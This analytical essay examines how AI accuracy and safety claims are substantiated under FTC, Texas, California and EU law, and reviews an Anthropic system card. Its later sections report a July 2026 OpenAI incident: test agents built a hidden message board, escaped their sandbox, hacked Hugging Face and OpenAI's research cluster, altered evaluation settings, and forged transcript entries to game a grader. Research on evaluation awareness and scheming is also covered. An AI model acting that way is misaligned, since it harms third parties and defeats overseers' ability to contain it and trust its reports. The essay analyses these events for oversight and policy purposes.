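Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* lasts 20 years and imposes no fine, but it requires Workado to email its subscribers about the settlement. It also bars Workado from claiming how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence, both when it first makes a claim and whenever it repeats one. If Alder were under the same order and replaced Alder 2 in June, it couldn't leave the 99.6% figure on its website without evidence that the new version performed as well.

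Workado must also keep records of its test data, how it processed that data, what it did to avoid overlap with the training data, and why it considered the data suitable for the product's expected uses. It has to keep any tests or complaints that contradict its claims. An investigator could learn far more about Workado's testing from those records than a reader can learn about either expert's testing from Judge Chhabria's opinion in *Kadrey*.

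Two advocacy groups wanted the FTC to require independent testing as well. The agency declined, replying that the ban on unsupported claims was enough. That is reasonable on these facts, since Workado failed to test at all. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), a notice asking for public comment, also described a duty to post a summary of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order has no such duty, although one of its definitions still refers to it. This omission is harder to defend, because customers will have to trust that the evidence exists unless the FTC asks to see it.

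### Pieces Technologies and the severe hallucination rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions and treatment. A hallucination is false model output that reads as fact. Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same number. A hospital can't tell from the names alone where "severe" begins. Doctors might disagree, for example, about whether to count a wrong dose that didn't harm the patient.

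Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces calculated its rate by sampling summaries at random, using a second AI to flag suspicious ones, and sending those for further review. The company also pointed out that the industry had no standard way to measure this rate.

The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. In September 2024 he and Pieces signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, a written promise that needs a court's approval under the "Voluntary Compliance" section of the Texas Business and Commerce Code. If Pieces advertises a metric, it must now disclose what the metric means and how it was calculated.

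The Office of the Texas Attorney General announced that its investigation had "found" deceptive claims. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing", stood by its rate, and thought the announcement misrepresented the agreement. It also stressed that it had paid no penalty, according to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*. The settlement is poor evidence of whether the rate was accurate, because "likely inaccurate" is an allegation that no court tested.

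A better reason to doubt the claim is the amount of checking needed to support it. To show with 95% confidence that severe errors occur less than once in 100,000 summaries, Pieces would need to check about 300,000 summaries without finding any severe errors. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work for one person. This is presumably why a company would have an AI do the first check, but then the result depends on what that AI misses.

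Suppose Pieces screens 300,000 summaries and flags 1,000, and reviewers find no severe errors among those flagged. If they then read 1,000 of the 299,000 unflagged summaries and also find none, the severe error rate among unflagged summaries could still be as high as 0.3%, which is 300 times the advertised limit. Pieces could narrow this range with little effort by planting known errors and counting how many the screen flags, the same check that Alder could run on its grader.

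The advertised rate had also fallen a hundredfold. Pieces Technologies had claimed a severe hallucination rate below 0.1% in a press release marking its first million summaries. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had produced more than 5.4 million by the time of the settlement. At the later rate, 5.4 million summaries would contain at most 54 severe errors, compared with 5,400 at the earlier rate. The software may have improved that much, or Pieces may have had more data or counted differently. A hospital could tell which only if it had the definition and method behind both figures, so the duty to disclose them is the most useful part of the agreement.

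### IntelliVision's claim of zero bias

IntelliVision, a California company, sold face-recognition software to makers of products such as home security systems. It advertised "zero gender or racial bias" and one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. It had submitted its algorithms to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for testing in 2019, 2022 and 2023. According to the FTC's *Complaint* against IntelliVision, NIST's public results showed that the algorithms' error rates differed by sex and region of birth, and that IntelliVision ranked outside the top 100 in December 2023 for how often an algorithm fails to match two photos of the same person.

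The company also claimed to have trained its software on millions of faces. It had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those images. The variants can help in training, but they don't represent millions of people.

No test could have supported some of the claims. IntelliVision advertised that a photo or video could not fool its software, but even 300 failed attempts to fool it would still be consistent with a 1% success rate. "Zero bias" has the same problem, and its meaning is unclear. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, refused to treat unequal error rates as the only definition of bias. Other definitions might consider the developers' intentions or how carefully they tried to avoid disparities. But IntelliVision hadn't said which definition it meant, so in his view it needed evidence for every reasonable one, including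 equal error rates.

Ferguson's reasoning applies to any undefined word attached to a test result. If Alder advertises "99.6% safe", some pharmacists will consider an answer unsafe if it omits a necessary warning, although Alder's scoring rule ignored missing warnings. Alder would have to test for missing warnings too, or state its definition of "safe" next to the number.

IntelliVision settled with the FTC, and the order bars the company from making claims about lack of bias without "competent and reliable testing", according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Order Prohibits Facial Recognition Tech’s Unbacked Claims* (2024). Lina Khan chaired the FTC when it brought the case. The agency applied the same rule in the Workado case, after Ferguson had replaced her.

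### Substantiation and Daubert compared

| Question | Expert evidence under Rule 702 | Advertising claims under FTC law |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the burden? | The side offering the expert | The company must show what evidence it relied on. In a contested case, the FTC must prove that this was inadequate. |
| When must the evidence exist? | By the time the judge rules | Before the company makes the claim |
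| What follows from failure? | The jury doesn't hear the opinion | An order restricting future claims, with penalties for breaking it |

For a developer, the most important difference is timing. Alder could run a careful test in August for the lawsuit and perhaps still get it admitted at trial. But that test couldn't supply the basis that an advertisement lacked when it ran in March, though the FTC might consider the test when deciding whether to bring a case or what order to seek.

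A witness can also make an opinion acceptable by narrowing it, but an advertiser is responsible for what reasonable customers understood its claim to mean, even if its engineers meant something else.

Workado could owe up to $53,088 for each future violation of its order. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation even when there is no previous order, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). Pieces, however, paid nothing.

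Substantiation law holds the company to a stricter standard than *Daubert* does but is more lenient toward the accuser, at least when the company settles. Because this case settled, nobody cross-examined the FTC about its 53% figure. An expert who called that figure "accuracy" in court would have had to explain the 74.5% figure.

### The objection that enforcement discourages disclosure

Enforcement over accuracy claims could reasonably lead companies to test less and publish less. Texas investigated Pieces over the error rate it published, but a competitor that published none would have had no figure to substantiate. IntelliVision submitted its software to a government laboratory for testing, and the results became evidence against it.

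Texas's view of its own law makes this worry more serious. Bracewell and Syed (2026) report in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* that the state's attorney general claims the power to pursue a deceptive statement even if no consumer relied on it or was harmed. They warn that old or obscure statements can lead to a violation. A sentence deep in a technical report would then carry some of the same risk as a slogan, and a cautious lawyer might advise Alder to cut the report.

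The objection is much weaker against the two FTC cases. The Norwegian students published a high score, said what kind of text it came from, and published the low scores too. The FTC didn't object to any of that. Workado could have lawfully advertised 98% accuracy on research abstracts, and its customers would have known to look for another product. Buyers lose very little if enforcement discourages only slogans such as "zero bias".

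They would lose more if developers stopped publishing detailed accounts of where their models fail. Regulators can reduce that risk by challenging the headline number but not a report that defines its terms and includes its bad results. The FTC's standard allows this because it takes into account the cost of testing and the benefit of a truthful claim. Texas's broader reading gives developers less assurance.

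## Safety reports under Californian and European AI law

California and the European Union require the largest AI developers to assess catastrophic dangers and report what they find, so these companies can no longer avoid trouble over accuracy claims about those dangers by staying silent. California leaves the public to judge most of the results, while the EU requires developers to send them to a regulator that can also run its own tests.

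### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Alder would be far too small to be covered. The law defines a catastrophic risk as, roughly, a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

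A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, and how it uses outside evaluators. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025) lists all ten subjects the framework must cover. The developer chooses its own thresholds but must follow its framework. If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

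By the day it releases a new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't require the developer to use outside evaluators. It also doesn't require the developer to report the number of attempts, the prompts or a margin of error, so a sentence as short as Alder's "2 of 500" might be enough. The developer sends summaries of its assessments of risks from using a model inside the company to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

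SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that called a model safe without testing it would struggle to use that exception. A developer that ran a weak test and described it accurately would probably not violate the ban, unless it had promised a stronger test in its own framework.

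The developer may redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

### How well California can verify the reports

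California's SB 53 follows the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), but critics think it requires too little verification. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

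In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including for the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This is only an allegation, but it concerns the easiest kind of violation for an outsider to notice. The group would have had much more trouble detecting a poor test behind a published assessment. California's AI safety law, SB 53, also didn't cover OpenAI's breach of another company's systems in July. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considers that omission a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

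In November the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, published *Trust but Verify*, a study of how California should carry out SB 53. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call the law a critical first step. They argue that governments face a dilemma, because acting too early could lock in bad rules and waiting could expose people to serious harm. SB 53 addresses this by requiring developers to produce evidence for later policy.

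ARI's criticism mostly stands, although Singer and colleagues seem to contradict it when they describe the law as empowering government bodies to verify companies' claims. The state can sue over a false statement, but SB 53 gives it no power to order a developer to hand over a model for testing. The Carnegie study itself recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

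The study is mainly a guide for officials, who must decide which companies to cover, how much detail to expect in a framework and which incident reports to read first. It is better evidence about gaps in the law than about whether developers now test their models more carefully. According to its disclosures, one writer has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

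### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act has its strictest rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including hostile testing, and document the results. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers.

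A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives more detailed requirements. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories promise to elicit a model's abilities as thoroughly as a realistic attacker would, and to give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection stops a developer from choosing its best examples, but five samples give little information about how often a model fails. If 20% of the outputs were dangerous, five random samples would include no dangerous ones about a third of the time.

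Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or a proper search finds nobody suitable. California law requires only disclosure. But the AI Office receives most of the European documents in confidence, so outsiders usually learn more from what a developer publishes to comply with Californian law.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these developers. It can demand documents, and if the documents aren't enough to establish whether a company complied, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code. It can also order a company to reduce a risk or take a model off the market, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that gives California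 and the EU the same summary with little detail therefore takes a much bigger risk in the EU.

The first cases may test how far these powers reach. The Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to unnamed people cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Bloomberg and Stanciuc, 2026). Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other organizations. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

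The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Lawyers were already disputing whether the exemption applied when the AI Office's inquiry became public in October, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Stanciuc's report suggests that the Commission may treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption covers the incidents, the regulator could examine the results of a company's safety tests but might have no authority over how safely the company ran them.

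### New York and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, resembles SB 53. The governor signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. Illinois has also passed a law on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A developer may be able to use one safety report in all three states, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that governments still disagree on important definitions and on which companies to cover.

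A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the federal government examine leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. The framework gives federal officials early access to models, which California lacks. But in November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, as The Information reported, so outsiders cannot judge the quality of its tests.

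### One safety claim in a system card

A system card is a technical report that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 1, 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic has since released version 5.2, but outsiders have reviewed in detail the earlier card's claim that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the company's "CB-2" threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

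A model crosses this threshold if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing new weapons. No test score corresponds to that. Mythos 5.1 exceeded some of the benchmarks Anthropic set for its automated tests, but the company treats these benchmarks only as early warnings. It based its conclusion mainly on experts' reports that the model had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgment and made mistakes that only a specialist would catch. This reasoning is sensible, but it means that no automated result could have forced Anthropic to announce that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic can also change the threshold, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes an updated one for new biological and chemical weapons.

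| Test | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings by chemistry experts | 3 experts | Two rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's. One gave it 0 out of 4. |
| Planning exercise | 2 teams with specialists, 3 without | Graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. |
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | 8 attempts, compared with 57 people | The model beat the 75th percentile of people on design and the 90th on prediction. |
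| Predicting whether altered virus shells would assemble | 8 attempts in each of 5 set-ups | The model beat a standard protein model. Anthropic had no human results for comparison. |

The samples are very small. Anthropic reports that no expert has yet rated a model as equal to a world-leading expert. If three randomly chosen chemists all decline to give that rating, the upper 95% bound on the share of chemists who would give it is 63%. The planning exercise was even less able to produce a conclusive result, because the two specialist teams would take the top two places one time in ten even if specialists had no advantage.

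The exercise arguably counts against Anthropic's claim. The teams had to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease, and one team without a specialist outscored a specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agrees with the organizers that generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise, though specialists were better at spotting technical problems. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but Anthropic describes no teams that worked without it, so the size of its contribution is unknown. The model might also be more or less useful for developing a weapon than for defending a crop.

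The comparison group is another weakness. The 57 people in the RNA test came from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology, but the threshold concerns a handful of world-leading specialists. A model could beat nearly all of the 57 and still be unable to replace one of those specialists.

Anthropic's case depends on the model performing poorly, so it matters a great deal how well the tests elicited the model's abilities. The experts generally used an earlier version without safeguards, with access to web search and research tools. That version sometimes refused or underperformed, and Anthropic suspects that these problems were somewhat worse than in the final model. The company acknowledges that this modestly reduces its confidence.

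The RNA test may also have underestimated the model. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimates that the human participants had two to ten times more resources than the model. The model's million tokens would cost about $50, while it puts a comparable scientist's pay at $150 to $250 an hour, and participants could spend up to three hours on the task. Money is a crude way to compare effort, but Anthropic's own results support the concern. The model improved on every measure when it had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight reports on earlier attempts. Anthropic changed the time, tokens and reports together, so a reader can't tell which helped.

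Anthropic holds its overall judgment "with some uncertainty" but gives no probability. That may be honest, since nobody has a good way to calculate one, but a regulator can't tell whether the company thinks its chance of being wrong is 5% or 40%. Anthropic did reduce the harm an error could cause by restricting access to advanced biology help, even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold.

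Readers can't check the test sequences, the experts' conversations with the model or how Anthropic chose the experts. Withholding the sequences is reasonable because future models could train on them, and publishing plans for weapons would be dangerous. Outside companies helped with parts of the work, such as Dyno Therapeutics, which graded the RNA test. Anthropic also gave outside testers a near-final version of the model to examine for other risks, but the reviewers found no sign that any outsider had assessed the overall conclusion. The reviewers called this apparent lack of outside assessment highly concerning, even though they agreed that the model probably falls below the threshold.

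Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic reports that a version of the model without safeguards scored within the range for its harmful-manipulation threshold. The company called this result inconclusive because the test seemed to have become too easy and used simulated people. Both reasons are good, but they would equally justify ignoring a reassuring score on the same test.

Evaluation awareness adds uncertainty that a reader can't measure. In its automated behavior audit, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 recognized a test and let this influence a substantive choice in 43% of conversations, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the company for barely estimating how the model's behavior changed. The audit was separate from the weapons tests, so the 43% figure doesn't apply to them. Even within the audit, a reader can't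 correct for the change without knowing its direction.

### What a single score hides

Even a large, simple test can mislead when a developer reports only one number. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants.

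The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants of each question. All five got at least one correct answer in every group of variants, so they had the ability but used it unreliably. The gap between answering a group correctly at least once and doing so consistently was 7.6 percentage points for the most reliable of the 18 models and 80.1 points for the least reliable.

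The same arithmetic applies to Alder's 99.6%. If errors are independent, a pharmacy customer who asks 50 medication questions has about an 18% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. A regulator concerned about repeated use would want to know that probability as well as the average.

Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five chosen models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the failure rate is higher than it would be on a random selection of easy questions. Google is also testing its own products against competitors'. Two of the five models used to choose the questions came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, which could make the exam slightly easier for OpenAI's models. Google released only about a fifth of the questions, so outsiders can't repeat the whole test.

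Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. A company therefore has less to worry about if it wants a model to read typed forms than if it wants it to read photographs of pill bottles, but it could not learn this from an overall score of 97%.

### Proposed reporting standards

Researchers have proposed at least a dozen formats for documenting models and their tests. STREAM, for example, focuses on chemical and biological evaluations such as Anthropic's. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines several kinds of record into one format and applies it to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models.

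Of the results in the database, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting that another researcher would need to repeat the test, such as the wording of the prompt or how randomly the model chose its words. When a developer and an outsider had reported the same kind of result, the outsiders had filled in 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. Some of the missing details may exist outside the database, but that is little help to a regulator who has to search for them.

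Of the pairs of models and tests, 98.2% had a result from only one party. When several organizations reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. These differences are a good reason to distrust a developer's number that nobody else has tried to reproduce, though they don't prove that anyone cheated, since small changes in a prompt can change a score.

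An evaluation card links each score to the test, subset and scoring rule behind it. Alder's card would have separate entries for questions about combining drugs and other medication questions, so a pharmacist could see the 2 failures in 40. The format is voluntary and allows partly completed cards.

The cards' most serious gap is that they mostly leave out decisions a developer makes before and during a test. Reuel and colleagues wanted to include only information likely to appear in published reports, and they suggest recording plans and trial runs in separate registries. This limit makes the cards easier to adopt, but a developer could complete every field and still conceal that it ran the test 20 times and published the best result. A regulator would therefore need both the card and the registry.

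### Why regulators rely on developers, and the objections

Developers have access to their models that outsiders usually lack. Anthropic could test versions of Claude without safeguards, and its researchers had used Mythos 5.1 in their daily work before its release. But outsiders lack this access largely because developers haven't granted it. Anthropic gave some access to METR, an outside evaluator that tested the model's ability to do AI research. The Commission can now demand such access.

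Developers know the most about how to get good work out of their models, but that doesn't make them experts on weapons, which weakens the argument from expertise. Anthropic had to recruit biologists and chemists for its tests. A regulator could recruit them too, although it would need money, and such people can already earn more at a developer.

Speed is a better argument. Anthropic published the card for version 5.2 about ten weeks after the one for 5.1, so a regulator that spent three months on one model would have finished after the next one came out. But test methods last longer than models, so the regulator could approve the methods in advance and repeat only a sample of the developer's tests on each new model.

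Developers also have a security reason for secrecy, because a detailed report on a model's ability to help with weapons could help someone build a weapon. They can give that material to a regulator in confidence, as long as the regulator protects it well. Security doesn't justify hiding how many experts took part in the evaluation or how many attempts the model was given, since neither number would help an attacker.

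The strongest objection to relying on developers is that they profit from a favorable result while controlling the threshold, the test and the conclusion. As with company-sponsored drug trials, careful methods may not remove the bias. Anthropic's card does, however, include plenty of bad news. The company raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low", and reported that the new model was less honest under pressure than other recent ones. These admissions make its other claims somewhat more believable, but they give little reason to trust less candid companies, and they don't show that the weapons tests were hard enough.

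Like the hearsay rules, California's law gives developers an incentive not to test too thoroughly. The legislature found that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The EU's code partly fixes the incentive by setting minimum standards for the tests, but only for companies that sign it.

Developers can reasonably argue that the law shouldn't make them all run the same test, because nobody yet knows how best to measure whether a model could replace a weapons expert and a required test might soon be obsolete. But these are poor reasons to reject common reporting rules. Whatever test it used, Anthropic could report how many biologists rated its model, how it chose them and how many attempts it discarded.

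## OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation breach and the role of outside evaluators

Courts and regulators usually assume that a model can't interfere with the test it is taking. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation escaped from their test environment, broke into another company's systems and then got into the research computers behind OpenAI's tests. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a command line. OpenAI published an account of the breach and let outside researchers investigate part of it.

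### From a hacking test to a real break-in

The evaluation, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can hack. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve hidden text called a flag. OpenAI ran its models with fewer safeguards than its products have to learn what the models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

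Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline. But the agents could all fetch software from the same internal store, and some discovered how to use it to leave each other messages and reach the internet. On July 10, an agent found publicly exposed login credentials for Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models. Over the next few days, hundreds of agents used the credentials and some previously unknown flaws to run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers.

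The intruders accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face replaced the stolen credentials, reported the attack to law enforcement and advised its users to change their access tokens, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, before anyone at OpenAI had realized where it came from. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and its staff identified the source the next day.

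By then the agents had also gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI as reporting that on July 19 five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" and admits that OpenAI missed earlier ones. An agent left the first message for other agents on May 12, during training. One OpenAI team noticed the messages and the internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't grasp their importance. They rebuilt the software store, which happened to erase the messages. The hacking tests resumed, and within days the agents had a new message board.

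### OpenAI's account and METR's

OpenAI asked METR, the outside evaluator that had also tested Claude, to examine the agents' behavior. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the same day as OpenAI's report.

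| | OpenAI | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May to July, including the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems | Mostly July 7–13 |
| Evidence | Its own records, staff and computers | About 1,300 agent transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, and talks with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Main motive | Cheating by looking up solutions, along with efforts to satisfy the grader | Learning how the grader worked, more than stealing answers |
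| Causes in training | Examined | Outside the agreed scope |

Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700, or 58%, joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so the attackers were at most about 3.5% of the total. The 58% figure shows how readily agents joined once they had found the others, while the 3.5% figure is closer to the chance that any one agent would attack a stranger's servers.

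The two accounts differ most on motive. Hugging Face also thought the intruders wanted answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the message board. But the agents believed the grader would read their logs and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness. They broke into Hugging Face to look for records of other test runs that would show how the grading worked.

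This explanation is more convincing than simple theft, because the agents could already produce the answers and had little use for stolen ones. OpenAI's account mentions the same belief about the grader, so the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis. The difference still matters for preventing another breach, because a company that thought its agents wanted answers might only hide the answers better, which would have done little to stop these agents.

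Their belief about the grader was wrong. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym checked only whether the flag was correct, although the published version does check how an agent got it.

### What METR could and could not check

For METR's first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample can show how the attack worked but not how many agents refused to take part, since the search would tend to miss those agents. After METR raised the problem of completeness, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, whatever they did there. The researchers could then establish that more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined the attack.

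To test whether the new data was complete, they took 100 random messages and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. A developer could run the same check on its own test logs, and an outsider could repeat it in a day.

METR's review had serious limits, which METR described at length. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that METR's 91-page report covers only the days around the attack, while OpenAI's 37-page report runs from the events before it to the days afterward. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed to seven questions. METR was not free to examine whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or how well the company had responded. METR also didn't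 see OpenAI's report before publication, so its work is not an endorsement of that report.

The researchers couldn't run the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. They therefore couldn't change one condition, such as the instructions, and see whether the agents still attacked.

They also couldn't read transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Sol made mistakes, such as leaving a lot of data out of a draft chart. In another case, it described an agent that had submitted malicious code under an innocent label but didn't plainly call this deceptive. METR saw no sign that Sol was lying but wasn't confident it would have noticed. A court should trust the counts of agents and messages, which come from fairly simple searches, more than the descriptions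 of how agents reasoned. A model from another company could have reread a sample of the transcripts to check Sol's conclusions.

### When a model can change its own score

OpenAI correctly points out that the agents gained nothing from the attack because it didn't improve their scores. This is not very reassuring, since the only reason it didn't help is that OpenAI's grader would already have accepted a flag that an agent got by cheating.

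This raises doubts about earlier scores too. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and before the incident OpenAI's models had produced a correct answer at least once for all but 198 of them. According to METR, the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be hacked through the intended weakness. If that holds for the tasks OpenAI used, about 270 to 360 of them couldn't be solved as intended, and the models had produced correct answers for at least 70 to 160 of those. Some of these answers may reflect real skill, if a model found a different weakness in the same program, but others may have come from cheating, and the score doesn't distinguish the two.

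The logs were not entirely reliable either, because some agents found a way to make their transcripts show one command while they ran another. METR found such false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it read. All were small, obvious experiments, but the researchers couldn't rule out that they had missed subtler ones. If a developer offered such a log as a business record, the opposing party could fairly call it untrustworthy because the model under test could alter it.

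METR's review period ended on July 13, six days before agents changed evaluation settings and took the grading code. METR did not examine those events, which bear most directly on whether OpenAI's scores can be trusted. OpenAI says it worked with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of the incident. To use any score from that week, a regulator would need to know which settings changed, when they changed, and whether OpenAI had rerun the affected tests from a clean copy.

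Whether cheating makes a model look more or less dangerous depends on what the test measures. On a hacking test, cheating makes the model look more skilled, so a developer relying on the score would probably overstate the danger from that skill. Cheating on a safety test makes the model look harmless. If Alder 2 could read its grader's instructions and learned that the grader only looks for the phrase "ask your pharmacist", it could add the phrase to every answer. Its unsafe rate would then fall without any customer being safer.

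Alder could prevent this by keeping the grader, its instructions and the logs on computers that Alder 2 can't reach. For skill tests, a developer could also include some tasks it knows are impossible. Every pass on such a task is a false positive, so the pass rate on them gives a rough estimate of how much cheating there is on the other tasks. But impossible tasks seem to encourage cheating. The 198 unsolved tasks were 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A tester should use few of them, isolate the agents properly and accept "this can't be done" as a correct answer.

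After the incident, OpenAI also tested whether its usual safeguards would have helped. The models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. That is good evidence that the July agents are a poor guide to what ChatGPT's customers will see. OpenAI adds that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This claim deserves less weight because the company had used hindsight from the investigation to improve its monitoring methods. If the current system includes those improvements, its success on the same incident is weak evidence that it would catch a different one.

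### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, can distort a test even if the model never tampers with the grader. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that given one test and one real conversation, it would rate the test as the more likely test 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and human judges scored 0.92.

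A model's awareness that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models behaved better when their written reasoning identified a test than when it didn't, and the researchers couldn't rule out that this awareness had caused part of the improvement.

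A little algebra shows how much awareness could hide at a level such as the 43% in Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2. If a model recognizes a share *q* of tests, fails at rate *a* when it recognizes one and at rate *u* when it doesn't, the measured failure rate is

*m* = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*u*.

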